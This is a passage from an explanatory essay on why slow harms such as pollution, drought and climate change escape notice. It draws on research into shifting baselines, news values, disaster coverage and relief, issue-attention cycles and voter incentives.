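A person who remembers childhood accurately sees more change every year. But older people die and younger ones replace them, so the average number of years that people's memories reach back stays roughly constant, while the thermometer record covers a longer period each year.

If the temperature instead jumped suddenly by 3 °C in one year and stayed there, people with a two-to-eight-year baseline would at first notice the full 3 °C. Their surprise would begin to fade in the third year and would be gone after eight. The total change would be the same as in the gradual case, but it would briefly be fifteen times as noticeable.

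Real temperatures do not rise in a straight line, so Moore and colleagues applied their shifting baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate in this century, all assuming high emissions. The warming is very large when measured from a fixed period (1981 to 2010), but only slightly above zero when measured from the shifting baseline. On average, 26% of years would seem cooler than people expected.

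The rule assumes that people rely on their own recent experience. Someone who reads a temperature record or listens to a grandparent has a longer lag.

### Real frogs

Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in slowly warming water until it dies. They add that the story is apocryphal. The zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how much heat amphibians can stand, told the ecologist Whit Gibbons in 2002 that frogs become more and more active as the water warms and try to get out. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in warming water, while intact frogs tried to escape. Some experimenters in the 1870s did report that intact frogs stayed put when the heating was slow enough, and the legend may come partly from their reports.

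A frog doesn't need to remember cooler water to find hot water unpleasant, and people also respond to harm they can feel directly. But in the weather study, people felt worse without treating the weather as unusual, and someone in a bad mood can blame many other things. If people don't connect their discomfort to its cause, the discomfort may not lead them to address it.

### An experiment that did not hold up

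For years, the best-known laboratory evidence that people accept gradual wrongdoing came from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In its first experiment, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount in each. They earned more by approving high estimates, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check caught them approving one that was more than 10% off.

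One group saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The other group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the first group approved 52% of them and the second approved 24%. Three further experiments in the paper also supported the idea that people overlook misconduct when it grows in small steps.

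A direct replication of one representative study from the paper, in which Bazerman took part, did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record the history of their joint data, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. According to the site, he never had access to the raw data for any of the four studies.

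A separate experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, found that people cheated at twice the rate when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. That result concerns people's own behaviour, so it can't show that they fail to notice when somebody else's gets worse. Observers may still accept gradual misconduct more readily than sudden misconduct, but these experiments no longer support that claim.

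### Seeing decline that isn't there

People often complain that things are getting worse, which they would rarely do if they always adjusted to gradual change. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected surveys in which people in at least 60 countries said that morality was declining, a complaint going back at least 70 years. But when surveys asked about the present, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before, the answers changed little over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that the decline is an illusion.

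A sceptic could reply that a shifting baseline would also produce stable answers. If people's standards of decency fell along with their neighbours' behaviour, they would go on rating their neighbours as fairly decent. This is a serious objection to questions that ask for a general rating, but a weaker one to questions about specific events, such as whether the respondent was mugged in the past year, because those answers depend much less on the respondent's standards.

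Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion of moral decline by two biases. People hear far more about strangers' bad behaviour than about their good behaviour, and the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones. The present therefore looks bad and the past looks better than it was. As this explanation predicts, the illusion weakened or disappeared when people judged those they knew well, or compared periods before they were born. The illusion is a reason to check older people's accounts of a better past against records where these exist.

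In the ten studies of *The tipping point of perceived change* (2017), Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein found that people needed less evidence to conclude that something had undergone a lasting decline than a lasting improvement. For example, participants took a few poor grades as a sign that a student had really got worse, but attributed a few good grades to luck. Participants also found the same graph of economic change more meaningful when the researchers described it as a decline.

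People can also stretch their idea of a problem as the problem becomes rarer. For *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked which ones were blue. When the blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. They did this even after the researchers had warned them and paid them to be consistent. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals.

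The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the related idea of "concept creep". *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) describes it as the gradual widening of categories such as "abuse", which has come to include emotional abuse and neglect as well as physical violence. A wider category can reveal suffering that people used to ignore, so widening isn't always a mistake. But if reported cases rise while the definition widens, the rise doesn't prove that the harm itself has grown.

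These results show that people are not generally blind to decline. Levari's experiment still fits the idea of a shifting baseline, because both involve people judging what they see now against what they have seen recently. When bad cases become rare, mild ones begin to look bad. If the same process works in reverse, mild cases will stop looking bad as serious ones become common, which is what Pauly and Diamond feared.

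### When adaptation hides decline

The pessimists and the fishers probably differed because they had different things to compare. O'Brien and Klein's participants saw the poor grades one after another or the whole decline on a single graph. A beginner in Arraial do Cabo sees only this year's catch and a few before it. People seem quick to recognise decline when they can see the evidence, but they miss it when the earlier evidence is in an archive or was remembered by someone who has died. A chart that shows the 1960s beside the present can provide the missing comparison.

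The respondents who believed in moral decline were comparing the present with an idealised memory. Without a good record, people tend to assume that the present is normal if they have no memory of the past, or that things have got worse if they remember it too fondly. Both errors could contribute to the age gap in Soga and Gaston's review.

People are most likely to adapt to a decline without noticing it when each year's change is small compared with ordinary variation and the whole decline lasts longer than their memories or careers. Damage is also easier to miss when it causes no distinctive sensation. The dioxin at Bien Hoa fits this description closely, and children who grew up beside the base have never known the place without it.

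People who adapt to gradual decline are more likely to notice it when it speeds up suddenly or crosses a limit that matters regardless of what they are used to. Villagers may not notice the water in their well dropping by a few centimetres a year, but they will notice when the well runs dry. By then it may be too late to refill it. Someone who had measured the depth every year could have warned them earlier, because the first measurement would not have shifted with people's expectations.

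People may notice a decline and still not deal with it. Most of the fishers in Arraial do Cabo knew that fish had become scarcer, but officials there barely enforced the fishing rules. Diamond thinks that failing to tackle a problem people have already noticed is perhaps the most common failure. The few who profit from the damage have a strong reason to continue, while each of the many people harmed has little to gain from stopping them. Mining companies in Montana, for example, dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds until 1971, when the state made them clean up. Some then extracted the ore and declared bankruptcy before they had to pay for the cleanup.

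## Why news reports events and misses processes

People who can't remember what a river used to be like depend on others to tell them. Journalists are well placed to do so, but they choose stories by criteria that slow harms rarely meet. Media scholars call these criteria *news values*. They are mostly unwritten, and reporters who apply them every day often find them hard to state.

Galtung, the sociologist who wrote about structural violence, and his colleague Mari Holmboe Ruge drew up the best-known list of factors that help an event become news. In *The Structure of Foreign News*, Galtung and Ruge (1965) proposed twelve factors and tested some of their ideas on Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They compared a journalist to someone turning the dial of a radio, who will never hear a station outside the dial's range, however strong its signal.

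"The Structure of Foreign News" (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) defines an event's *frequency* as the time it needs to unfold and acquire meaning. The paper argues that a news outlet is more likely to report an event if this time is close to the interval between its issues. A murder happens between one morning's paper and the next, so a reporter can tell the whole story at once. A dam takes years to build, and newspapers ignore it until the inauguration. In a battle where someone dies every minute, a daily paper reports the battle and not each death, but a paper that came out every minute might report on individual soldiers. By the same reasoning, websites that publish around the clock should suit slow processes even less than the morning papers of 1965 did.

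Galtung and Ruge used frequency to explain some of their other factors. Journalists prefer stories about named people, partly because a person can act within a day, while a social structure is hard to place in time and hard to photograph. They also prefer bad news, partly because destruction is quick. An accident can instantly kill a person who took many years to raise. Slow harm doesn't fit this pattern because it is bad news that develops as slowly as good news.

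Weeklies, monthlies and yearbooks partly make up for what the dailies miss, and Galtung and Ruge wanted journalists to be better trained to report long-term developments. They also warned that their factors were hypotheses they had not demonstrated.

### Testing and revising the list

Two British academics with backgrounds in journalism, Harcup and O'Neill, tested the factors on ordinary news in *What Is News?* (2001). They examined 1,276 lead stories from the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* in March 1999 and found frequency in 472 of them, or 37%. Many of the other stories were about trends, speculation or even the absence of an event, and some didn't make clear when anything had happened. Their new list of news values includes celebrity, entertainment, surprise and magnitude, but not frequency. They also noticed that a good picture could get an otherwise weak story into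 the paper. In a second revision, also called *What is news?* (2017), they made arresting images, video and audio a separate news value.

These results show that newspapers do print stories about processes, but not how often a process becomes a story. Harcup and O'Neill looked only at published articles, so a slow harm that nobody reported could not appear in their sample. They also had to judge for themselves which factors a story contained. For example, they asked whether twenty deaths in ten road accidents are "bigger" than five deaths in one rail crash. The road accidents kill four times as many people, but an editor would have to add them up to make them a single story.

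A better test is to start with a list of harms and check which of them reached the news. Researchers have done this for natural disasters and causes of death.

### Two storms in India

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School, and American television covered the shooting but not the storm. The storm's victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, another storm in India had killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. There was less competing news then, and the networks covered the storm. Two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released US relief.

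In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg use these storms to introduce a study of 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They wanted to know whether television coverage causes the government to send help. Simply comparing coverage with aid cannot show this, because a terrible earthquake attracts both cameras and aid. Politicians may also alert journalists to disasters they already plan to help with.

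Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for things that affect how much coverage a disaster gets but are unrelated to its severity. They used the Olympic Games, which take up time on the evening news, and "news pressure", the number of minutes that the networks give to their top three stories. On the day of the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, news pressure reached sixteen and a half minutes, leaving little time for other news. Disasters that struck on busy news days were no more or less severe than others.

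When the top three items ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance that the networks covered a disaster fell by about 4 percentage points, and the chance of US relief fell by about 3. If the lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief, then

effect of coverage = fall in chance of relief ÷ fall in chance of coverage = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

Out of every 100 disasters, about four lose their coverage when the news is busy and three lose their relief, so coverage decided whether relief was given in about three of those four cases. After allowing for the severity of each disaster and using the Olympics as well as news pressure, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 25 points, and applies only to borderline disasters, those that make the news when little else is happening. Across all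 disasters, they think the average effect is at most about 16 points, because the largest disasters get relief anyway and many small ones never do.

Eisensee and Strömberg also tested whether big stories might reduce relief by distracting officials from foreign disasters, as well as by crowding out coverage. They dropped the one-third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year, and the estimated effect hardly changed, although it became less precise. They also left out the four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, and disasters during the remaining Games were still less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of US relief.

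### How many deaths equal one volcano death

Eisensee and Strömberg's study is better known for another result, an estimate of how many people each type of disaster must kill to have the same chance of television coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person. The estimate holds the country, the date and the number of people affected constant. They write in their introduction that 40,000 people must die in a drought, but their table of results lists 38,920 for food shortages and 2,395 for droughts. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) correctly uses the figure for food shortages.

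| Type of disaster | Share covered by US television | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share receiving US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Fire | 14% | 12 | 13% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 | 6% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 | 1% |
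| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

Nobody observed 38,920 deaths from hunger getting the same coverage as one death in an eruption. The number comes from a model in which the chance of coverage rises with the logarithm of the number of deaths:

deaths needed = e^(g / b)

Here *g* is the gap in the chance of coverage between volcanoes and another type of disaster with the same death toll, and *b* is how strongly coverage responds to deaths. For food shortages, *g* is 0.64 and *b* is about 0.06, which gives a ratio of roughly 39,000. Because *g* is in the exponent, changing it by its standard error for food shortages, 0.10, multiplies or divides the ratio by about five.

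The data also included only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered 3% of them, or about one. The famous ratio therefore depends heavily on a single case. The evidence for droughts is stronger because there were 326 of them. The networks covered 4% of droughts and 30% of volcanic disasters, although the average drought killed about 18,700 people and the average volcanic disaster about 850.

### Foreign coverage since 2016

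Two other economists have since run a much larger test using newspapers and websites. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed about 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries, together with a register of 3,769 disasters. They measured how much more often foreign outlets mentioned a country in the three days after a disaster began there. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) also gives 3,769 disasters, but University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) gives just over 2,600.

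Foreign coverage of the affected country rose by 7.4% after an earthquake, 2.9% after technological accidents such as transport crashes, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. Fetzer and Garg found no systematic rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Coverage also increased sharply once a disaster had killed more than about twenty people.

The result for droughts is weaker evidence than it looks. An earthquake starts at an exact time, but a drought's start date is partly a matter of convention, and few people notice anything unusual in the three days after it. If newspapers published a small but steady number of articles about a drought over eight months, this method would probably miss them. Fetzer and Garg found the same pattern with a window from a week before the start date to a week after it, but two weeks is still short for a drought. They also set statistically weak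 increases to zero, which would remove many small rises. The result for floods is harder to explain this way, because most floods develop within days.

### What Americans die of

Disasters are unusual by definition, so these two studies offer little evidence about harm that happens every day. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 with how often the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website mentioned them. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only sixteen people in the country that year. The three outlets divided their coverage very similarly despite their different politics.

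Heart disease takes decades to develop, but it is also a common cause of death, so we can't tell whether editors pass over it because it is slow or because it is familiar. Accidents are a useful comparison because they are both sudden and common. They caused 7.8% of the deaths and received about 10% of the coverage in the *New York Times*, so suddenness alone did not bring them much extra attention. Homicide and terrorism are also sudden, but they have an attacker, which slow violence lacks.

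### The case for reporting events

The simplest defence of these choices is that news exists to report what is new. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. A newspaper that covered causes of death in proportion to their toll would soon lose its readers. Our World in Data accepts this argument and admits that its own articles don't match the scale of the world's problems either. It adds that readers are more likely to click on stories about murders than on stories about kidney disease, so journalists are not solely to blame.

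This is a good reason not to report every death from heart disease, but it doesn't justify ignoring a trend. If a death rate doubles over twenty years, that is new information, even though the change didn't happen on any single day. Earlier research cited by Our World in Data found that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. Slow improvements get overlooked too. Someone who relied on headlines might not know that American death rates from cancer and heart disease have fallen greatly.

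The defence also assumes that readers understand how selective the news is. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, though crime fell a great deal over the period. Frequent crime reports may have contributed to this mistake, but the surveys can't show that they did, and people tend to believe in moral decline for other reasons too.

Event-driven news does less damage if other institutions keep track of slow harms. US disaster relief offers some encouragement, because the government sent relief to 30% of droughts, a higher share than for earthquakes or volcanoes and second only to insect infestations, at 68%. This may be because droughts affected so many people, 5.7 million on average. When the number of people affected by a disaster rises tenfold, the chance of relief goes up by about ten percentage points, but the chance of news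 coverage goes up by only three. Officials seem to have taken into account people who lost their crops or water, while television producers looked mostly at the number of deaths.

But these shares do not account for severity, and droughts might have received even more relief if television had covered them. Food shortages and epidemics also tend to develop gradually, and food shortages received relief in only 13% of cases and epidemics in only 12%.

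Some governments now set aside money for "forgotten crises" that get little coverage. In *How news coverage influences countries’ emergency aid budgets*, the media researcher Martin Scott suggests that they reconsider how they do this. Other donors may not be following the news when they set their annual budgets, so a government that tries to correct an imbalance may create a new one. Scott sees more promise in paying in advance into shared funds, such as the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, because officials can then respond to each crisis without having to find new money.

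### Slowness, distance and pictures

A slow harm may get little coverage because it is slow, because it happens far from the audience, or because it produces no striking pictures. Nixon's comparison of the Niger Delta with the Deepwater Horizon cannot separate these explanations, but the larger studies can at least separate the effect of distance from that of disaster type.

Eisensee and Strömberg found that the type of disaster made a large difference to coverage after controlling for the country, and that the continent made a large difference after controlling for the type of disaster. A disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many people as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of appearing on American television. Droughts got less coverage than earthquakes even after controlling for location, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The comparison of causes of death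 supports this, because the victims and the audience were in the same country.

Nearby disasters can get less news coverage than distant ones. In August 2017, floods in South Asia killed over 1,200 people while Hurricane Harvey killed 70 in Houston, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The Wire Science counted 3,282 stories about Harvey in India's English-language media that month, compared with 2,250 about the floods in the Indian state of Bihar and 344 about those in neighbouring Bangladesh. These disasters all involved sudden flooding, so slowness can't explain the difference. Wealth may be part of the reason. Kong and Purves, in *Analyzing Geographic Bias of Newspaper Articles Reporting Global Climate Disasters*, found that British newspapers' attention followed economic wealth more closely than it followed the disasters themselves.

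Fetzer and Garg found that personal ties between countries, measured by the number of Facebook friendships, also matter. Their model predicts that German media would give a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh about as much extra coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy. Ties alone explained only 0.5% of the variation in coverage, while the type, death toll and duration of the disaster explained about 12%. Together they explained about 19%, which suggests that ties matter mainly by changing how much coverage a given death toll receives.

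Slowness is much harder to separate from a lack of pictures. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency, wrote that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes do, which could mean that they unfold more slowly or that they provide fewer pictures. None of the three studies measured the pictures available to editors. Fetzer and Garg describe earthquakes and wildfires as visually striking, but they infer this from the type of disaster.

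Cold waves arrive quickly but are hard to film, and they got about as little coverage as droughts. This suggests that speed is not enough without pictures or some other kind of drama. Floods are usually quick and easy to film, but American television covered only 9% of them, and foreign coverage did not rise systematically after them. Floods were also the most common type of disaster in the American study, so editors may have found them too familiar. But the food shortages show that rarity doesn't guarantee coverage either. Researchers could separate the effects of speed and pictures by offering editors the same story with and without a dramatic picture, and varying whether the deaths occurred in one day or over a year.

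The disaster studies also leave out the slowest harms. Both started from a register of disasters with recorded dates, so even the droughts they cover are short compared with the contamination at Bien Hoa. A poison that kills one person every two weeks will kill 26 people in a year, more than the twenty deaths at which foreign editors begin to take notice. But those 26 deaths don't share a single date, so neither study could have included them.

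## Why political attention fades before slow harms are dealt with

Slow harms sometimes make the news. In the summer of 1997, exceptionally large blooms of blue-green algae appeared in Finnish waters. Nutrients from farms and sewage had been feeding algae there for decades, a process called *eutrophication*, but the 1997 blooms gave newspapers dramatic pictures and a possible health risk to report. Critics attacked the environmental authorities for being unprepared. Such public alarm can push a government to act, but it rarely lasts more than a few years. Cleaning up a lake or a sea can take decades.

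In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in most domestic problems goes through an *issue-attention cycle*, surging and then fading, often before anyone has solved the problem. He thought a public sense of crisis reflects this cycle more than any change in the problem itself.

### The issue-attention cycle

Downs divided the cycle into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are worried, but the public pays little attention. Finland before 1997 fits this only roughly, because it had already passed a Water Act in 1962.

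The next stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when a dramatic event alerts the public and politicians promise to solve the problem quickly. Downs thought American leaders were especially likely to do this, because voters expected them to say that every problem had a solution. In Finland, the alarm of 1997 led to a national algae monitoring network the following year.

People then begin to realise that a solution would take money and sacrifices, because part of the problem comes from something that benefits millions of people. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but takes people where they want to go. To starve the algae, farmers would have to change how they fertilise their fields. Much of the pollution in the eastern Gulf of Finland also comes from around St Petersburg, where Finnish voters have no say.

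As people realize the cost, public interest gradually declines. Some get discouraged, others find the problem threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually causing alarm. The old one enters the post-problem stage, which Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Finnish news coverage of algae didn't follow these last stages. Lyytimäki (2015), in *Prospects for environmental communication based on 25 years of newspaper coverage*, counted articles in the country's most widely read newspaper, *Helsingin Sanomat*, from 1990 to 2014. Coverage of eutrophication rose after 1997 and then returned every summer, when the algae bloomed and there was little other domestic news. The monitoring network helped by regularly sending journalists press releases. Even so, only about 0.1% of the newspaper's articles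 mentioned the subject.

The summer stories may not have put much pressure on politicians. The share of articles on eutrophication that mentioned blue-green algae rose from 24% before 1997 to 49% from 1997 onwards. Many of these articles presented sunny, windless weather as the main influence on the blooms, and readers who blame the weather have little reason to demand stricter rules on fertiliser. Lyytimäki also suggests that such reporting can lead people to accept summer algae as normal, which would contribute to shifting baseline syndrome.

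### Which problems lose attention

According to Downs, problems that go through the cycle generally share three traits. Most people suffer from them much less than some minority does. The arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problems are not exciting in themselves, or have stopped being exciting, as when American television no longer showed riots every night.

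Slow harms almost always lack excitement because they have no dramatic event of their own. They fit the rest of Downs's description to varying degrees. Dioxin at Bien Hoa harms a small minority, but hardly anyone profits from leaving it in the soil, and the main obstacle is the cost of removing it. Climate change fits better, since nearly everyone who burns fossil fuel benefits from it, and at any given time only a minority suffer badly, many of them in other countries. Smog fits less well because it affects most of a city, so by Downs's reasoning it should hold attention longer. According to the political blog Power Line, Downs expected the environment to take longer than most issues to go through the cycle.

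Downs also believed that conditions are usually worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. If a problem is already easing, fading interest may do limited damage. But carbon dioxide keeps building up in the air while people lose interest, so the harm can be greater at the end of the cycle than at the beginning.

Some slow harms may never cause alarm. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) presents a model in which people judge some issues partly by how much others seem to care about them. If such an issue gets worse gradually, everyone sees that nobody else is worried, and it may become a priority only after a long delay. If people rely heavily enough on how much others seem to care, the issue stays a low priority even after the harm has reached its maximum. This is only a model, but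 it could help explain why most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about climate change while few rank it above the economy.

### Testing the cycle

Downs based his account on his own impressions of American politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. The paper treated this activity as a sign of political interest. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Public works peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s and welfare in the 1960s, while two-thirds of the environmental changes came in the 1970s.

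In the five policy areas that Peters and Hogwood compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This probably overstates the lasting effect, because the period they label the 1930s covers less than seven years and the one they label the 1970s covers more than twelve, which inflates the later counts. Activity in one of the five areas, education, also peaked in the 1970s by their own figures, so there is no later decade to compare with its peak.

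Still, the general pattern agrees with Downs's own observation that a surge of interest leaves laws and agencies behind. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for President Johnson's War on Poverty. It was still running programmes in 1972, although poverty was no longer a leading public issue. Congress replaced the office in 1975, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, outlived it. Peters and Hogwood found that replacing an organisation in this way was more typical than doing nothing further once the first enthusiasm had passed.

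The Netherlands shows a similar gap between talk and legislation. For *Political Attention to Environmental Issues* (2009), Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries tracked the environment in a national newspaper, the coalition agreements between governing parties, the annual Queen's speech and new laws. The environment's share of the coalition agreements peaked in 1989 and never returned to that level, but environmental laws made up a larger share of all legislation as the talk faded. Many of these laws referred to European Union policy, so some of the pressure may have come from abroad. A count of laws can't show whether the air or water got cleaner.

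Public interest can also come back. In *Helsingin Sanomat*, climate coverage first peaked in the late 1980s, stayed low for years, then peaked three more times between 2007 and 2009. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) describes research showing that discussion of climate change dropped when COVID-19 arrived and later recovered towards its earlier level. Researchers who compared people's attention with their worries found much stronger evidence of a limit on attention than of a limit on worry. People who stop discussing a problem may therefore still worry about it, and Downs's account of boredom may exaggerate how much they have changed their minds.

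Some subjects hardly fade from public attention. Peters and Hogwood note that the economy and foreign affairs dominate Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem so heavily that other concerns may go unmentioned. They add that the Second World War could not have faded from attention in the way Downs described, because people could not ignore it while it continued. Slow harms are rarely that hard to ignore until late in their course.

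### Sudden events and sudden changes in policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful and widely known event that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. One example is the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989, after which Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The oil in the Niger Delta, by contrast, escaped in many separate leaks, none of which shocked the world in the same way. Nigeria's government at the time was also very different from America's, so the lack of a single disaster can't be the only reason for the weaker response.

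As Breeman and colleagues write, drawing on Birkland, the effect of a focusing event depends on the meaning that political actors attach to it. Much of the criticism after the Finnish blooms was about how badly the authorities had warned the public, when it could have been about farming. The monitoring network was a sensible answer to that criticism because it lets swimmers find out where the algae are, but it doesn't remove any nutrients from the water.

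Baumgartner and Jones describe American policy as usually changing little from year to year but occasionally changing a great deal. Their theory of *punctuated equilibrium* explains this partly by limited attention. A government can't reconsider everything at once, so it leaves most subjects to specialists who broadly agree and make small adjustments. If outsiders begin to see an issue differently, it can reach a legislature or the front pages, and the old policy may collapse quickly.

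Suppose a slow harm grows by one unit a year, and a government acts only when the harm has outgrown its policy by ten units. Policy stays the same for ten years, then jumps by ten units. On average, policy is five units behind the harm, so the response is delayed but not a complete failure.

The outcome is worse if people's baseline also shifts. Suppose the harm grows by one unit a year, and voters compare it with its level five years earlier and press the government to act only when they notice a change of ten units. By the lag rule, they notice a change of only 1 × 5 = 5 units however long the harm goes on growing, so they never press for action. A focusing event or a long record could lead them to do so by showing them the whole change at once.

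Real agendas do move in jumps. Breeman and colleagues examined 270 yearly changes in the share of a Dutch newspaper's coverage given to particular environmental topics. Most were tiny and a few were very large. The distribution's *kurtosis*, which is high when there is a sharp central peak and long tails, was 3.28, compared with 0 for a normal distribution.

Slow-moving institutions only partly explain why political attention fades. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *Why are policy agendas punctuated* examined Belgian parliamentary questions and news coverage from the 1990s and found that both friction and cascades contributed to abrupt shifts in attention. Friction is the resistance an issue must overcome before politicians take it up. In a cascade, politicians and journalists take up an issue because others have done so. Both can keep a slow harm off the agenda, because it seldom produces a shock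 big enough to overcome the friction or gives anyone a reason to take it up first.

### What American voters reward

Even a politician who understands a slow harm may have little to gain by preventing it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties and similar areas between 1988 and 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning.

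Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Using average relief spending across the whole country, Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Governments also sent more relief to counties that had supported them in the previous election, which could have created a misleading link between relief and votes, but they controlled for each county's previous result.

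They then estimated what preparedness is worth. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so

damage avoided per dollar = (0.105% × $47.0 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

A flood wall goes on working after the next election, so this counts only part of the benefit. Healy and Malhotra reduced the value of later benefits by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, which over four years means dividing by 1.17 and by 1.26. Adding up all future cycles gives

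total value of a dollar ≈ $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

This is an average for the projects that governments chose. If they had already picked the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less. But there is a large margin between $1 and $15, and preparedness received only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

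The title of Healy and Malhotra's paper suggests that voters are short-sighted, but the paper's tests point to another explanation, that voters may simply like receiving money. Voters did not reward preparedness even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded relief payments to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as money for clearing debris. Few preparedness programmes paid individuals, and the estimate for those that did is too imprecise to show whether voters would have rewarded them.

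Healy and Malhotra studied sudden disasters, so their result applies to slow harm only by analogy. The incentive to prevent slow harm is probably even weaker. A town that builds a flood wall will at least see it hold back water one day, but nobody can identify the person who would have developed cancer in 2050 if a factory had not cleaned up its waste. The clean-up also benefits everyone nearby instead of paying individuals directly.

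Voters' indifference may not be permanent. Route Fifty reports on research that attributed opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about its advantages over relief, rather than a lack of personal experience of disasters. If that is right, better information could give politicians more reason to fund preparedness.

### Profiting from delay

So far the explanation has been that people are distracted, bored or badly informed. A rival explanation is that slow harms persist because those who profit from them delay action and encourage doubt. Downs acknowledged this possibility when he wrote that a problem's causes may benefit a powerful minority, and he named the automobile and highway lobbies. But in his account the public mostly loses interest on its own.

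Even local officials can have a reason to keep a danger quiet. Magontier (2020) argues in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?* that a flood wall protects a town but also reveals to home buyers that the town floods. To test this, he measured how closely the area hit by each storm matched the areas where local newspapers had readers. Newspapers cover a storm more when it hits many of their readers, whether or not the town's officials want the publicity.

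In areas hit by a storm, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure of coverage raised the number of protective projects by 54%. Where coverage was low, local governments undertook no such projects after a storm. Cost probably doesn't explain this, because the federal government pays at least 75% of it. Coverage mattered most for visible structures, and less for measures such as buying up land, which reveal less about the danger. The result suggests that somebody can benefit from people's lack of information, but it doesn't prove that officials were hiding anything, because newspaper stories may also have persuaded residents to demand protection.

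The tobacco industry is the best-documented case of a business manufacturing doubt. Smoking is a slow harm, since lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts. In January 1954, after research linking cigarettes with cancer had alarmed the public, American cigarette makers placed an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised that the companies would pay for research. The 1969 Brown and Williamson memo that Nixon quotes calls doubt the company's product. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled, based largely on internal documents, that the companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

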